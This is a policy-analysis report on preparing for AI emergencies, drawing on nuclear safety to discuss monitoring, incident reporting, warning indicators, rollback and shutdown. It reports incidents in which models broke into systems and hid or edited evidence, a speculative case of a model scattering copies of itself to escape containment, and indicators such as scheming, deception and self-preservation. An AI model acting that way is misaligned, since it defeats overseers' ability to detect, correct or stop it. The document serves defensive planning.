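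One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions until researchers hid the model's reasoning, which gives some support to the pessimism about monitoring. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain how monitoring could also weaken without anyone making an obvious mistake. They used public documents to model a generic AI company whose engineers work with a coding agent, and applied three methods of hazard analysis from other industries. When such a company installs a new model, its monitors are still tuned to the old one. Staff also grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data,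 so they can't show how often this happens.

Under this assumption, responders cannot ask the suspect model to investigate itself. They should also be wary of any checker built on the same model, and of tests the model helped write, which may share any bias it has.

Planners still have to decide how much damage to plan for. If they assume that the model is bad but staff passwords can be trusted, their plan could have the same kind of gap as the American nuclear rule, which does not mention batteries. A company might write its plan for that milder case and then run an exercise in which the passwords are compromised too.

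### Five functions that should survive

The table lists what should keep working in this damaged state. The AI functions and the pairings come from this reference's own analysis, not an official standard.

| AI safety function | What it means in practice | Closest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Stop harmful actions | People can halt the model or cut off its tools without its cooperation | Cooling the fuel in the reactor |
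| Keep weights and credentials secured | Neither an intruder nor the model can copy the weights or use passwords to reach other systems | Maintaining the containment |
| Keep essential services running | Hospitals, banks and other users have another way to work when they lose the model | Cooling the used fuel, which needs attention even when the reactor is off |
| Preserve evidence | Records survive somewhere the model cannot change them | Water-level gauges in the fuel pools |
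| Keep people able to communicate | Responders can reach one another through a channel the model can neither read nor disable | Arrangements for getting outside help |

These functions can conflict, as the nuclear ones did at Fukushima Daiichi. Halting a model may interrupt a hospital's work. Wiping a compromised machine destroys the evidence on it, so it is usually better to disconnect the machine and leave it intact. Disconnecting a whole office may also cut off the chat system that responders are using.

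The AI list is less certain than the nuclear one. Engineers can derive the need to cool reactor fuel from physics. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) points out that reactors also come in a fairly small number of well-understood designs, and that their accidents usually follow a similar course. AI systems vary more in design and can fail in more ways, so the list depends on judgement and may be missing something. For example, the list would do little if a company's leaders used an obedient model to seize power, because the people able to stop the model would be the ones misusing it.

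### After the shutdown

AI's biggest advantage in this comparison is that a model does nothing once engineers halt it, while a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

This advantage depends on reaching every copy of the model, and it does not extend to what the model has already done. Switching off Mythos 5, for example, would not have removed its malicious software from the systems that had run that software.

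Copying is the hardest problem to fit into the nuclear comparison. Given suitable hardware, a thief who copies a model's weights can run a working model in another country, whereas a damaged reactor can contaminate the land around it but cannot produce a second reactor elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues conclude that governments have few options once weights have spread, and that preparation for theft should therefore be mostly prevention. The containment requirement in the table is thus stricter for AI than for a reactor, whose operators can still limit a leak after it starts.

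### An emergency that reacts

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to regain control. An accidental case might involve many AI agents competing for the same resource faster than anyone can intervene. An automatic circuit breaker suits this case because the agents aren't working against the response. It is similar to a reactor shutting down automatically when a reading passes a limit. Disconnecting the agents stops the problem, and people can investigate before reconnecting them.

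An adversarial system might hide, wait or persuade someone to let it continue. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends increasingly severe measures, each kept in force until responders verify that the system is contained. In one imagined case, a model scatters pieces of itself across consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles the model. This case is speculative, and Gruetzemacher accepts that it might take too much computing power.

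Responders may not know at first which case they face. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 was pursuing an assigned task rather than trying to escape, but it still hid evidence of what it had done. A company should therefore keep its response plan where its models cannot read it.

Adaptation also makes probabilities less useful. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails to start because pumps do not adapt to safety measures. In 2008 the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* criticised the department for modelling bioterrorism with probabilistic event trees alone, which multiply the chances of successive steps. Terrorists choose their steps, and strengthening one defence may lead them to try a different attack. The same would apply to an AI system that looks for a way round its restrictions.

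### Seconds instead of hours

AI emergencies can also move faster than nuclear ones. The published material that Carlucci and colleagues examined includes a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which a model taking one action a second would take 1,800 actions. They point out that a correct order to stop can still arrive too late if an alert waits in a queue or approval takes too long.

Some AI failures will be slower. Anthropic's incidents unfolded over many hours, long enough for a person to step in. For faster failures, the equivalent of FLEX's first phase would be protection that is already in place and works without an operator, such as blocking outgoing traffic by default.

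Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI circuit breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. That is sensible for a coding agent in a test, but a hospital that relies on a model to check drug doses would first need another way to check them.

### The same fault everywhere

FLEX's depots can be small because a single disaster is unlikely to hit many plants at once, whereas a faulty model update could reach every customer on the same day. Suppose 3,000 companies rely on one model and each has arranged a backup, but 2,500 of them have chosen the same backup. Its provider could take on any one of these companies, but it probably wouldn't have enough computers to serve all 2,500 at once.

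Spare copies are also less useful in software. A second identical pump helps because the two may wear out at different times, but two copies of a program with the same flaw will both fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI developers need several layers of protection because no single technique guarantees enough safety. But a filter, a monitor and a code reviewer that all run on the same model may miss the same problems.

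### Who has to be ready

The NRC could write to every American reactor operator in an afternoon, but no government has a complete list of the businesses that use a particular AI model, and most of those businesses need no licence to use it. Only a few companies train frontier models, though, and a fairly small number of cloud companies provide the computers. If a model stays on those computers, these companies can stop its harmful actions and secure its weights. Keeping essential services running falls mainly to the customers, many of whom have never planned for losing the model.

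A nuclear licence also makes one operator responsible for the plant. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public AI frameworks they studied name a role with authority to widen a model's use, but none with authority to narrow it. Companies may have assigned that authority internally, but outsiders cannot check.

### What other fields offer

Ee and colleagues think cybersecurity is a better model for AI than nuclear power, because its systems change quickly and determined attackers keep looking for weaknesses. When they wrote in 2023, about 20,000 new flaws in common software became public each year. Cybersecurity experts also have experience with intruders who are hard to find. Attackers linked to Russia used updates from the software company SolarWinds to infect 18,000 companies, and three years later experts still weren't confident that they had uncovered the full extent of the attack.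 An AI developer could similarly be wrong to believe it has found every stolen copy of its model.

For unfamiliar threats, Ee and colleagues recommend organising defence around functions such as governance, access control and monitoring. Catalogues of known attack methods are useful but offer less protection against new ones. Cybersecurity and nuclear engineering have arrived at much the same approach, which is some reason to trust it. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that a list of functions makes it hard to set priorities or judge how well an organisation is covered.

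Pandemic planning is a more useful comparison for AI failures that spread. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report warning signs within a set time, even while the danger is uncertain. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a failure in British pandemic planning to warn against planning for the most likely scenario. Influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

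Counter-terrorism deals with opponents who adapt, and it tries to detect their intentions before they act. Wasil and colleagues borrow this approach when they suggest using intelligence to detect plans to steal model weights. But focusing on terrorism can lead planners to neglect other dangers. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list. AI planners who read only about nuclear reactors could similarly overlook other dangers.

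China has taken a broader approach. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), it classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee has adapted the country's general four-phase emergency process for AI. This gives officials an existing way to assign responsibilities and mobilise resources, but they would still need to know how to stop a model.

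Mengesha and colleagues propose rating each government capability against a wide range of AI scenarios instead of relying on one comparison. In their pilot, existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber emergencies but were much less ready for loss of control. Being able to mobilise institutions helped in most scenarios but was decisive in only 4%, while being able to contain a deployed model was decisive in 32%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the team did the ratings itself and had covered only 13 of 65 capabilities.

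### Could the comparison do harm?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies borrow terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering but leave out the standards that gave them meaning. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should calculate risks and society should decide which to accept. AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and West, who write mainly about military uses, object to companies setting their own.

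A company could misuse the five functions by publishing the table and describing its preparations as nuclear-grade without ever showing that it can stop anything. A measurable promise, such as halting every hosted copy of a model within thirty minutes, would make that harder. It would not settle whether thirty minutes is good enough or who should decide. Public officials decided what was good enough for American reactors.

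*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties rather than power plants. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect, develops faster and is mostly in private hands. Hatz replies that a comparison can still supply concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid and make ambitious policies easier to discuss. On this view, it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

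This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to refute because it counts both similarities and differences as support. It does not justify applying nuclear results to AI. The calculation that FLEX could roughly halve one part of a plant's risk is not evidence of how much a similar programme would reduce the risk from AI. Developers would have to test their own systems to find that out.

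## How would responders recognise an AI emergency that no test described?

People responding to an unfamiliar AI emergency will probably notice that something is wrong well before they understand it. If their plan requires them to know the cause before acting, they may wait too long. American nuclear operators worked from plans like that until the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They now respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, so they can protect the fuel before they know what broke. AI developers could do the same, although they have less idea what to measure, and most of their alarms would be false.

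### What the crew at Three Mile Island could not see

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the rising pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had relied on a control-room light that seemed to show the valve was closed. The light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve.

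The plant had no gauge for the water level in the vessel that held the fuel. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, that vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. The staff judged the level from a separate tank, which was filling up, so they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the fuel overheated. The Commission concluded that if the staff had left the water running, the fuel would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

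In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake at low power and did no serious harm. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer and at another power company, and an NRC official, had recognised the danger, but nobody had told the other plants what their operators should do.

The emergency procedures of the time made a wrong diagnosis especially serious. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that workers had to identify the accident before they could choose which steps to follow. Even the right diagnosis was little help if those steps called for a broken pump. Under the newer procedures, the crew checks a few key readings, acts on whichever is out of range, and then checks again. If the reactor is losing water, they add more, whether the cause is a stuck valve or a cracked pipe.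 If somebody repairs a pump an hour later, they may be able to use it then.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report from the consultancy Wood-Leaver and Associates, warned that different accidents can have similar symptoms, so a crew might still respond ineffectively. It recommended tracing many possible accidents through the procedures in advance to check that the crew would respond correctly to each.

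The procedures also need upkeep. After Fukushima, NRC inspectors surveyed the separate guidelines that crews use once fuel is damaged. Lochbaum reports that every plant had them, but only 60% had used them in an exercise and only 47% had formal controls to keep them up to date. At one reactor in Tennessee, the guidelines included a step to switch on hydrogen-removal equipment that the owner no longer maintained.

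### Symptoms of an AI emergency

An AI developer might plan to disconnect the servers that store its model weights if someone steals the weights. Staff cannot use this trigger, which is based on a cause, until they have confirmed a theft. With a trigger based on a symptom, they might disconnect the servers when an unusually large transfer leaves for an unfamiliar address, and then find out why. That would work whether the cause was a thief, a model copying itself, or something nobody had considered. The UK AI Security Institute acted on a symptom in July 2026, when it ended its test runs within an hour of an alert about data leaving one machine.

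Each of the five AI safety functions proposed earlier has symptoms that people could watch for. The ones below are only illustrations.

| Safety function | Possible sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Stop harmful actions | The model's tools keep receiving requests after a stop command |
| Keep weights and credentials secured | Someone uses the same password from two distant places at once |
| Keep essential services running | Several customers report missing or bizarre results on the same day |
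| Preserve evidence | Two records of the same event disagree, or one has a gap |
| Keep people able to communicate | Responders receive an instruction that nobody sent |

The first row avoids the mistake operators made at Three Mile Island, where they took a light showing that a valve had been signalled to close as evidence that it had closed. Similarly, a dashboard showing that engineers have sent a stop command doesn't show that the model has stopped. Network traffic and the computers' power use are better evidence.

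Knowing the cause still helps because it allows a narrower response. If investigators trace the trouble to one stolen password, they can cancel it and leave everything else running. Responders should therefore act first on the symptom, with a step that is quick and easy to reverse, and then use the diagnosis to decide what to do next.

Some symptoms call for more than one check. In the saline example, a sudden burst of hospital orders could come from agents reacting to a rumour or from the start of a real epidemic. Suspending the agents helps if the cause is a rumour, but may lead to deaths if it is an epidemic. A planner who tested the procedure against both cases in advance would see that someone needs to phone the wards before suspending the agents.

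### From a claim to a report

The closest AI proposal is in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security in public use. The developer would support a broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, with narrower claims about what particular kinds of attacker could do with it. It would support those narrower claims with evidence, such as a trial in which novices found no more software flaws with the model than without it.

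An incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". The developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency would coordinate an emergency response if needed. It could later investigate the cause, with access to the model and its records, and require developers to improve their safeguards.

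Ortega works through an imagined attack on an electricity grid. The developer has claimed that its model could help with a cyberattack but that its safeguards reliably prevent this. The developer then discovers that someone has used the model to write convincing fake emails to the grid's employees. Staff look up the claim, see that this misuse weakens it, and telephone the agency six hours after the discovery. They describe the attack, explain which connections they have blocked, and pass on what they know about the attacker. The agency warns the grid company and checks that the attacker has not yet attacked the grid itself. Twenty days later it begins an investigation, which finds that the attacker had a new way round the safeguards.

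Ortega argues that this definition is easier to apply than one from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which asks whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. The developer does much of the thinking in advance, so staff can compare an event with written claims even when no expert is on call. Both definitions cover near misses, so staff need not wait for anyone to get hurt. The agency would still have to pass on the warning, which the NRC failed to do after Davis-Besse.

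Ortega's definition works particularly well for listed dangers whose tests rested on a false assumption, because the national security case would state many of those assumptions. Apollo Research, Ortega's employer, summarises the proposal in *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) and compares choosing a definition to running a company's cybersecurity team. If the definition is too narrow, the team misses attacks; if it is too wide, the team wastes time; and if it is too complicated, attackers gain time while staff work out whether it applies.

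### When the argument never covered the matter

The developer in Ortega's example had not foreseen fake emails, and the event counted as an incident only because the claim about safeguards was broad. If the developer had claimed only that a novice could not use the model to break into the grid's control systems, fake emails written by an experienced criminal would not have weakened that claim. The developer would then have had nothing to report.

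Ortega recognises that the rule gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. One suggested remedy is for the agency to review each case before release and require broad claims, including that the list of risks is comprehensive. That last claim would help most with unlisted dangers, since any serious surprise would weaken it. But if almost any surprise counts, the definition becomes nearly as vague as the one it was meant to improve on. Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

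The saline shortage would probably still go unreported, because a case about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would contain nothing about hospital supplies. A developer could cover such events with a second rule that requires it to report any failure of a safety function, and any harm above a stated size, whatever it had claimed beforehand.

Ortega designed the proposal for models in public use and left out companies' internal use and models whose weights anyone can download, so it is unclear whether it would have applied to the intrusions during Anthropic's tests. The 24-hour deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and Ortega does not specify how hard a developer must look for one. A company that discovered a January intrusion in August could still meet the deadline by reporting it the next morning.

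*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes immediate escalation for stolen weights, loss of developer control, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends doing so before anyone confirms harm because there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole danger. However, the first step in its procedure is to ask whether AI was a cause of the incident. The hospitals running out of saline might not know that, so someone would have to be allowed to raise the alarm when AI was only a possible cause.

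### Seven warning indicators

Intelligence agencies have long watched for signs of an attack, such as unusual troop movements, rather than waiting for proof of one. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, applies this method to AI. It proposes seven indicators, each a worrying type of behaviour, and uses the term "indication" for documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

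| Indicator | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues a goal of its own while appearing to cooperate |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works on its operators to get round their control |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by lying or leaving out important facts |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond what it is allowed |
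| Goal misgeneralisation | Skilfully pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, after doing well in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe after release |

They also propose a six-level warning scale. Level 0 is normal operation, and at Level 1 the indicators appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 involves a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

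*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) applied the scale to that summer's incidents and rated them Level 2. Yet it found three indicators in the UK institute's case alone: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The model had also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The scale does not make clear whether a case must meet every condition for Level 4 or only one. The UK case reached Level 4 if one is enough, but not if all are necessary, because the incidents were not widespread and the UK institute found no resulting harm. Two careful people could therefore rate the same case two levels apart, which would matter a great deal if officials used the level to decide whether to wake a minister.

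The scale is better suited to tracking a trend over months than to starting an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that unknown dangers may develop in ways their indicators miss, and that a model may already be in wide use by Level 4. The seven indicators also describe misconduct by a model, so the saline agents would probably trigger none of them, because they did what their users wanted.

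Gradual failures are hard to recognise with any of these methods. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considers an AI system that slowly drifts from the interests of an institution that deliberately gave it access to its work. Responders have no break-in to detect and perhaps no single event to investigate. Someone has to judge whether the system still serves its purpose, and staff who have adapted to it are badly placed to do so. Outsiders could instead compare its current work with a sample from a year earlier.

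### No agreed point at which to call an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the American policy institute RAND, also found that governments and companies had no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and people can modify openly available models with hardly any oversight.

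They also found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An engineer who saw something alarming might know whom to tell inside the company, but nobody had decided when the company should treat it as more than an internal problem.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write and practise escalation procedures. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns. That protection could matter most for a danger that no test described, because the first evidence may be one employee's unease. Some expert testers felt that OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users, was slightly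 off before any measurement showed a problem.

Independent checking has increased since the RAND report, and in 2026 outside reviewers found gaps in a leading developer's internal monitoring. IST's scale is one attempt to set the missing thresholds, but it still leaves room for disagreement over the UK case, which suggests that the problem remains.

### Records the model cannot change

Investigators were lucky that a data recorder preserved a large amount of information about the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC did not require one, but the reactor's manufacturer had installed it temporarily while the plant was starting up and had never removed it. The printer that logged alarms fell behind events and then jammed, and several instruments went off their scales.

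Developers have to decide in advance what to record, because nobody can go back and record an AI incident after it happens. In Ortega's example, investigators receive everything the attacker sent to the model, everything the model produced, including its written reasoning, the developer's instructions, and details of the tools the model used. They would also need to know exactly which version of the model was running, what it had permission to do, and whether anyone had recently changed the monitors. A separate record of network traffic would let them check the model's account against what its machine sent.

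According to IST, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's models took over four and a half days. The models worked in short-lived sessions and used public text-sharing and file-sharing sites to keep track of their progress. When a session ends, records stored only there may disappear. A group of state attorneys general later instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, but this could not recover any records already lost.

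The records should be on a separate system, under passwords that neither the model nor its ordinary operators hold. The model's machine should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Otherwise the model, or an intruder using its access, could remove evidence that responders need. Separation also protects the records from accidental loss, such as when an engineer wipes a compromised machine.

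Keeping every record puts customers' privacy at risk, because their conversations may contain medical or commercial secrets. A developer could reasonably keep full records of its own tests and internal agents for years, and keep customers' data for a shorter time unless an alarm goes off. The developer might then never understand some failures that develop slowly in public use.

### When most alarms are false

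Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Let *p* be the share of runs that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags. The chance that an alarm is real is *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006. The monitor would flag about five of those six, along with about 1,410 harmless runs, so only one alarm in 262 would be real. At 15 minutes per alarm, one person would need about nine weeks to check them all.

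The same monitor would do much better where incidents are more common. *Signals in the Noise* reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank CLTR, found 698 credible scheming-related incidents in over 183,000 chatbot transcripts. In the UK institute's test, ten of 122 runs involved harmful action against outsiders.

| Setting | Share of cases that were bad | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
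|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 0.004% | 5.4 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| Shared chatbot transcripts | 0.4% | 628 | 1,823 | 26% |
| UK institute's cyber test | 8% | 9 | 1.1 | 89% |

These rates are rough because Anthropic's first search missed some runs and users decided which chatbot transcripts to share publicly, perhaps choosing ones in which something strange had happened. But the rates differ enough to affect how people should respond. An alarm during a difficult cyber test with an open internet connection is probably real, and staff should stop the run at once.

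An alarm can be worth acting on even when it is probably false. Suppose pausing a test run costs $100, and an intrusion that continues does $1 million of damage. If one alarm in 262 is real and a pause stops the intrusion, each pause prevents about $3,800 of damage on average, so the company should pause every time. Cutting off a hospital's drug checks could do far more harm than pausing a test run, so responders would want better evidence first.

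People also start to ignore alarms that are nearly always false. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a shift supervisor testified that the plant's control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. More than 100 went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to pick out the important ones. Automatic pauses would help because the company could make a run safe before a tired reviewer looked at it.

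A second check would reduce the number of alarms that reach a person. If it was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag only about 14 harmless runs in Anthropic's search, and roughly one in four of the remaining alarms would be real. But requiring both checks to agree would also miss more harmful runs, catching 81% instead of the 90% that the first check catches alone. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both monitors read the same transcript, so the second should use different evidence, such as the network records.

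## What does it take to roll back or shut down a deployed AI system?

A well-prepared developer can switch off a faulty model within hours, and often faster. Repairing what the model has already done takes much longer and is sometimes impossible. Rollback replaces the model with an earlier version so customers can keep working, while shutdown stops every copy that the developer and its hosting companies control. Both are hardest when hospitals, power companies or the developer's own security staff can't work without the model.

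### A faulty update withdrawn in 78 minutes

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a small update about new attack methods. An error in the update crashed them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, and machines that connected only after that were unaffected, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). But more than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

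Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update did not repair the machines it had already crashed. Some kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, so CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a workaround. Staff often had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its earlier level by 29 July, ten days later.

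CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. If it had started with 1% of machines and waited for results, the same error might have crashed about 80,000 devices instead of eight million. Customers could choose to run the main software one or two versions behind, but this type of update went through a separate channel that did not offer that choice. CrowdStrike later promised staged releases, more control for customers and tests of rollback.

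AI developers change their products through several channels, so a customer who has chosen to stay with one version of a model may still receive a new safety filter or new standing instructions overnight. The model itself usually runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, which makes it easier to replace. But replacing it won't repair records that an agent has already changed on a customer's own computers.

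### Switching to an earlier version

The developer first needs an earlier version that it trusts and can run immediately. It needs that version's instructions, filters and tools as well as the model weights, because the older model may not work properly with the newer ones. It also needs enough computers to run the old version. If it has moved 95% of its computers to the new model, the old one can serve only about one customer in twenty until engineers load it onto the rest. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update even though it had an older version. Sending a little real traffic to the old version at all times would at least show that it still works.

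To roll back a deployed model, engineers redirect new requests to the older version, which may take only minutes. Agents in the middle of long tasks are harder to move. Unless someone ends their sessions, they may keep using the faulty model until they finish, and the older model may be unable to pick up a half-completed task. Engineers should check which version is producing responses before announcing that the rollback is complete.

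Many business customers set their software to use one exact version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. Switching the default to an older model does not affect them. The developer has to move these customers or cut them off, and either could break their software. For example, a program that expects a date in one format may fail when the older model writes it in another. Cloud companies also sell access to models through their own platforms, so the developer needs them to make the same switch.

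Models derived from a faulty model can remain in use after it is shut down. A customer may have trained it further on company documents, or the developer may have used its answers to train a smaller, cheaper model. Either could have the same fault. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for restricting models after release, includes withdrawing individual models that customers have trained further. The developer can do this only if it has recorded which model each one was derived from.

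### Clearing stored memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks, and the notes remain when operators roll back the model. Suppose a faulty model wrongly records that the finance director has approved all payments under $10,000. After the rollback, the older and otherwise reliable model reads this note and pays a fraudulent invoice.

Deleting a false note from an agent's memory may not be enough. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that deletion usually removes one copy of an item and leaves others derived from it, such as a summary. Restoring the whole memory from a backup would remove the false note and its copies, but also everything useful the agent had learned since the backup. A better first step is to stop the agent from reading anything written since the fault began, and to keep those notes for investigators. Staff can then restore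 the agent's access to the good ones.

Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any form of rollback. These works restore an agent's memory, undo a half-finished task, or, least often, reverse effects in the outside world, such as a payment. The survey covers published work, so some commercial products may do better.

### Reversing actions already taken

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how to roll back a running agent. The system returns the agent to a saved checkpoint, then takes a compensating action for each effect the agent has had since then. If the agent booked a hotel, for example, the system cancels the booking. This works only if the system has saved checkpoints and logged every action, and if each action has a compensating action.

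Software can automate part of a rollback. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) presents a tool that records an agent's actions and looks up a compensating action for each. If it finds none, it treats the original action as having had no side effects, which is dangerous in an emergency. If nobody had written a compensating action for a bank transfer, for example, the recovery would appear complete while the money was still missing.

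It is safer to assume that an unfamiliar action can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how easily someone could undo their effects, and put any unrecognised action in the most severe class. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115, or 57%, as irreversible. In their scheme, a change can be exactly reversed only if there is a full record of how things were before, permission to restore them, and no outsider who has seen the change or acted on it. For example, deleting a confidential message that an agent posted publicly isn't an exact reversal if outsiders have already read it.

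The 57% is a rough figure. When Sufi reviewed 150 of the ratings with an AI system's help, his ratings matched the originals in only 75 of the 148 cases he decided, and most of the differences were towards a more severe class. The figure also counts each tool once, however often agents use it.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring a saved copy undid the agent's change but erased the person's later work. Merging the versions preserved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. The longer a company waits to roll back, the more legitimate work will be mixed with the agent's mistakes.

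### When the older version has the same fault

Rolling back helps only if the older version is safer, which is likely if the trouble began soon after an update. But the two versions may share training data and methods, and the older one may have had the same fault without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems, as Mythos 5 did, so switching from Mythos 5 to either of them would not have removed the danger.

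Rolling back may also fail because the cause lies outside the model. If a customer has connected a badly designed payment tool, an older model may misuse it too. The older model may even be easier to misuse deliberately, because attackers have had longer to find ways around its safeguards. *Deployment Corrections* therefore allows for withdrawing previous versions as well when it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem.

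Before rolling back, responders can rerun the failed tasks on the older version. If it fails in the same way, they should not switch to it. Success is weaker evidence because the fault may be rare. If the older version makes the same harmful mistake once in 200 attempts, the chance that 100 reruns all go well is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so responders would probably miss the fault. If another mistake could kill someone, they should shut down the affected service rather than rely on a short test.

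### Shutting down in stages

The measures below run roughly from the least disruptive to the most. The speeds are estimates for organisations that have prepared, not measurements.

| Measure | Who can act | Likely speed | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a feature or tool | The developer, or the customer that connected the tool | Minutes | Tasks that need it |
| Block users | The developer | Minutes for known accounts, longer if staff must check identities | Those users' work, including that of innocent users |
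| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them, often a customer | Minutes to hours | Other programs that use the same credentials |
| Stop serving the model | The developer and the cloud companies that sell it | Minutes to hours | Every product built on the model |
| Stop training | The developer | Minutes | Training progress since the last saved copy |
| Cut computing power | The hosting company | Minutes with a prior agreement, otherwise hours or longer | Anything else on those machines, possibly including evidence |

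A developer can disable a single feature of an AI system, which lets most customers keep working. Google did this in February 2024 when it paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people, a case that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites as a precedent. A developer can also slow a model down by limiting how many requests it handles. But a narrow measure may leave the system able to do the same thing another way. If an agent can send email through a web browser, disabling its email tool will not stop it from sending messages.

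Blocking accounts works well against a few known attackers, at least until they open new accounts. When the developer doesn't know who the attackers are, it can block everyone except customers on an approved list. *Deployment Corrections* suggests preparing this list in advance and gives emergency services and energy companies as examples of customers to include.

A developer can cut off some users and not others only if it can tell them apart. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check its users, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*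 (2026).

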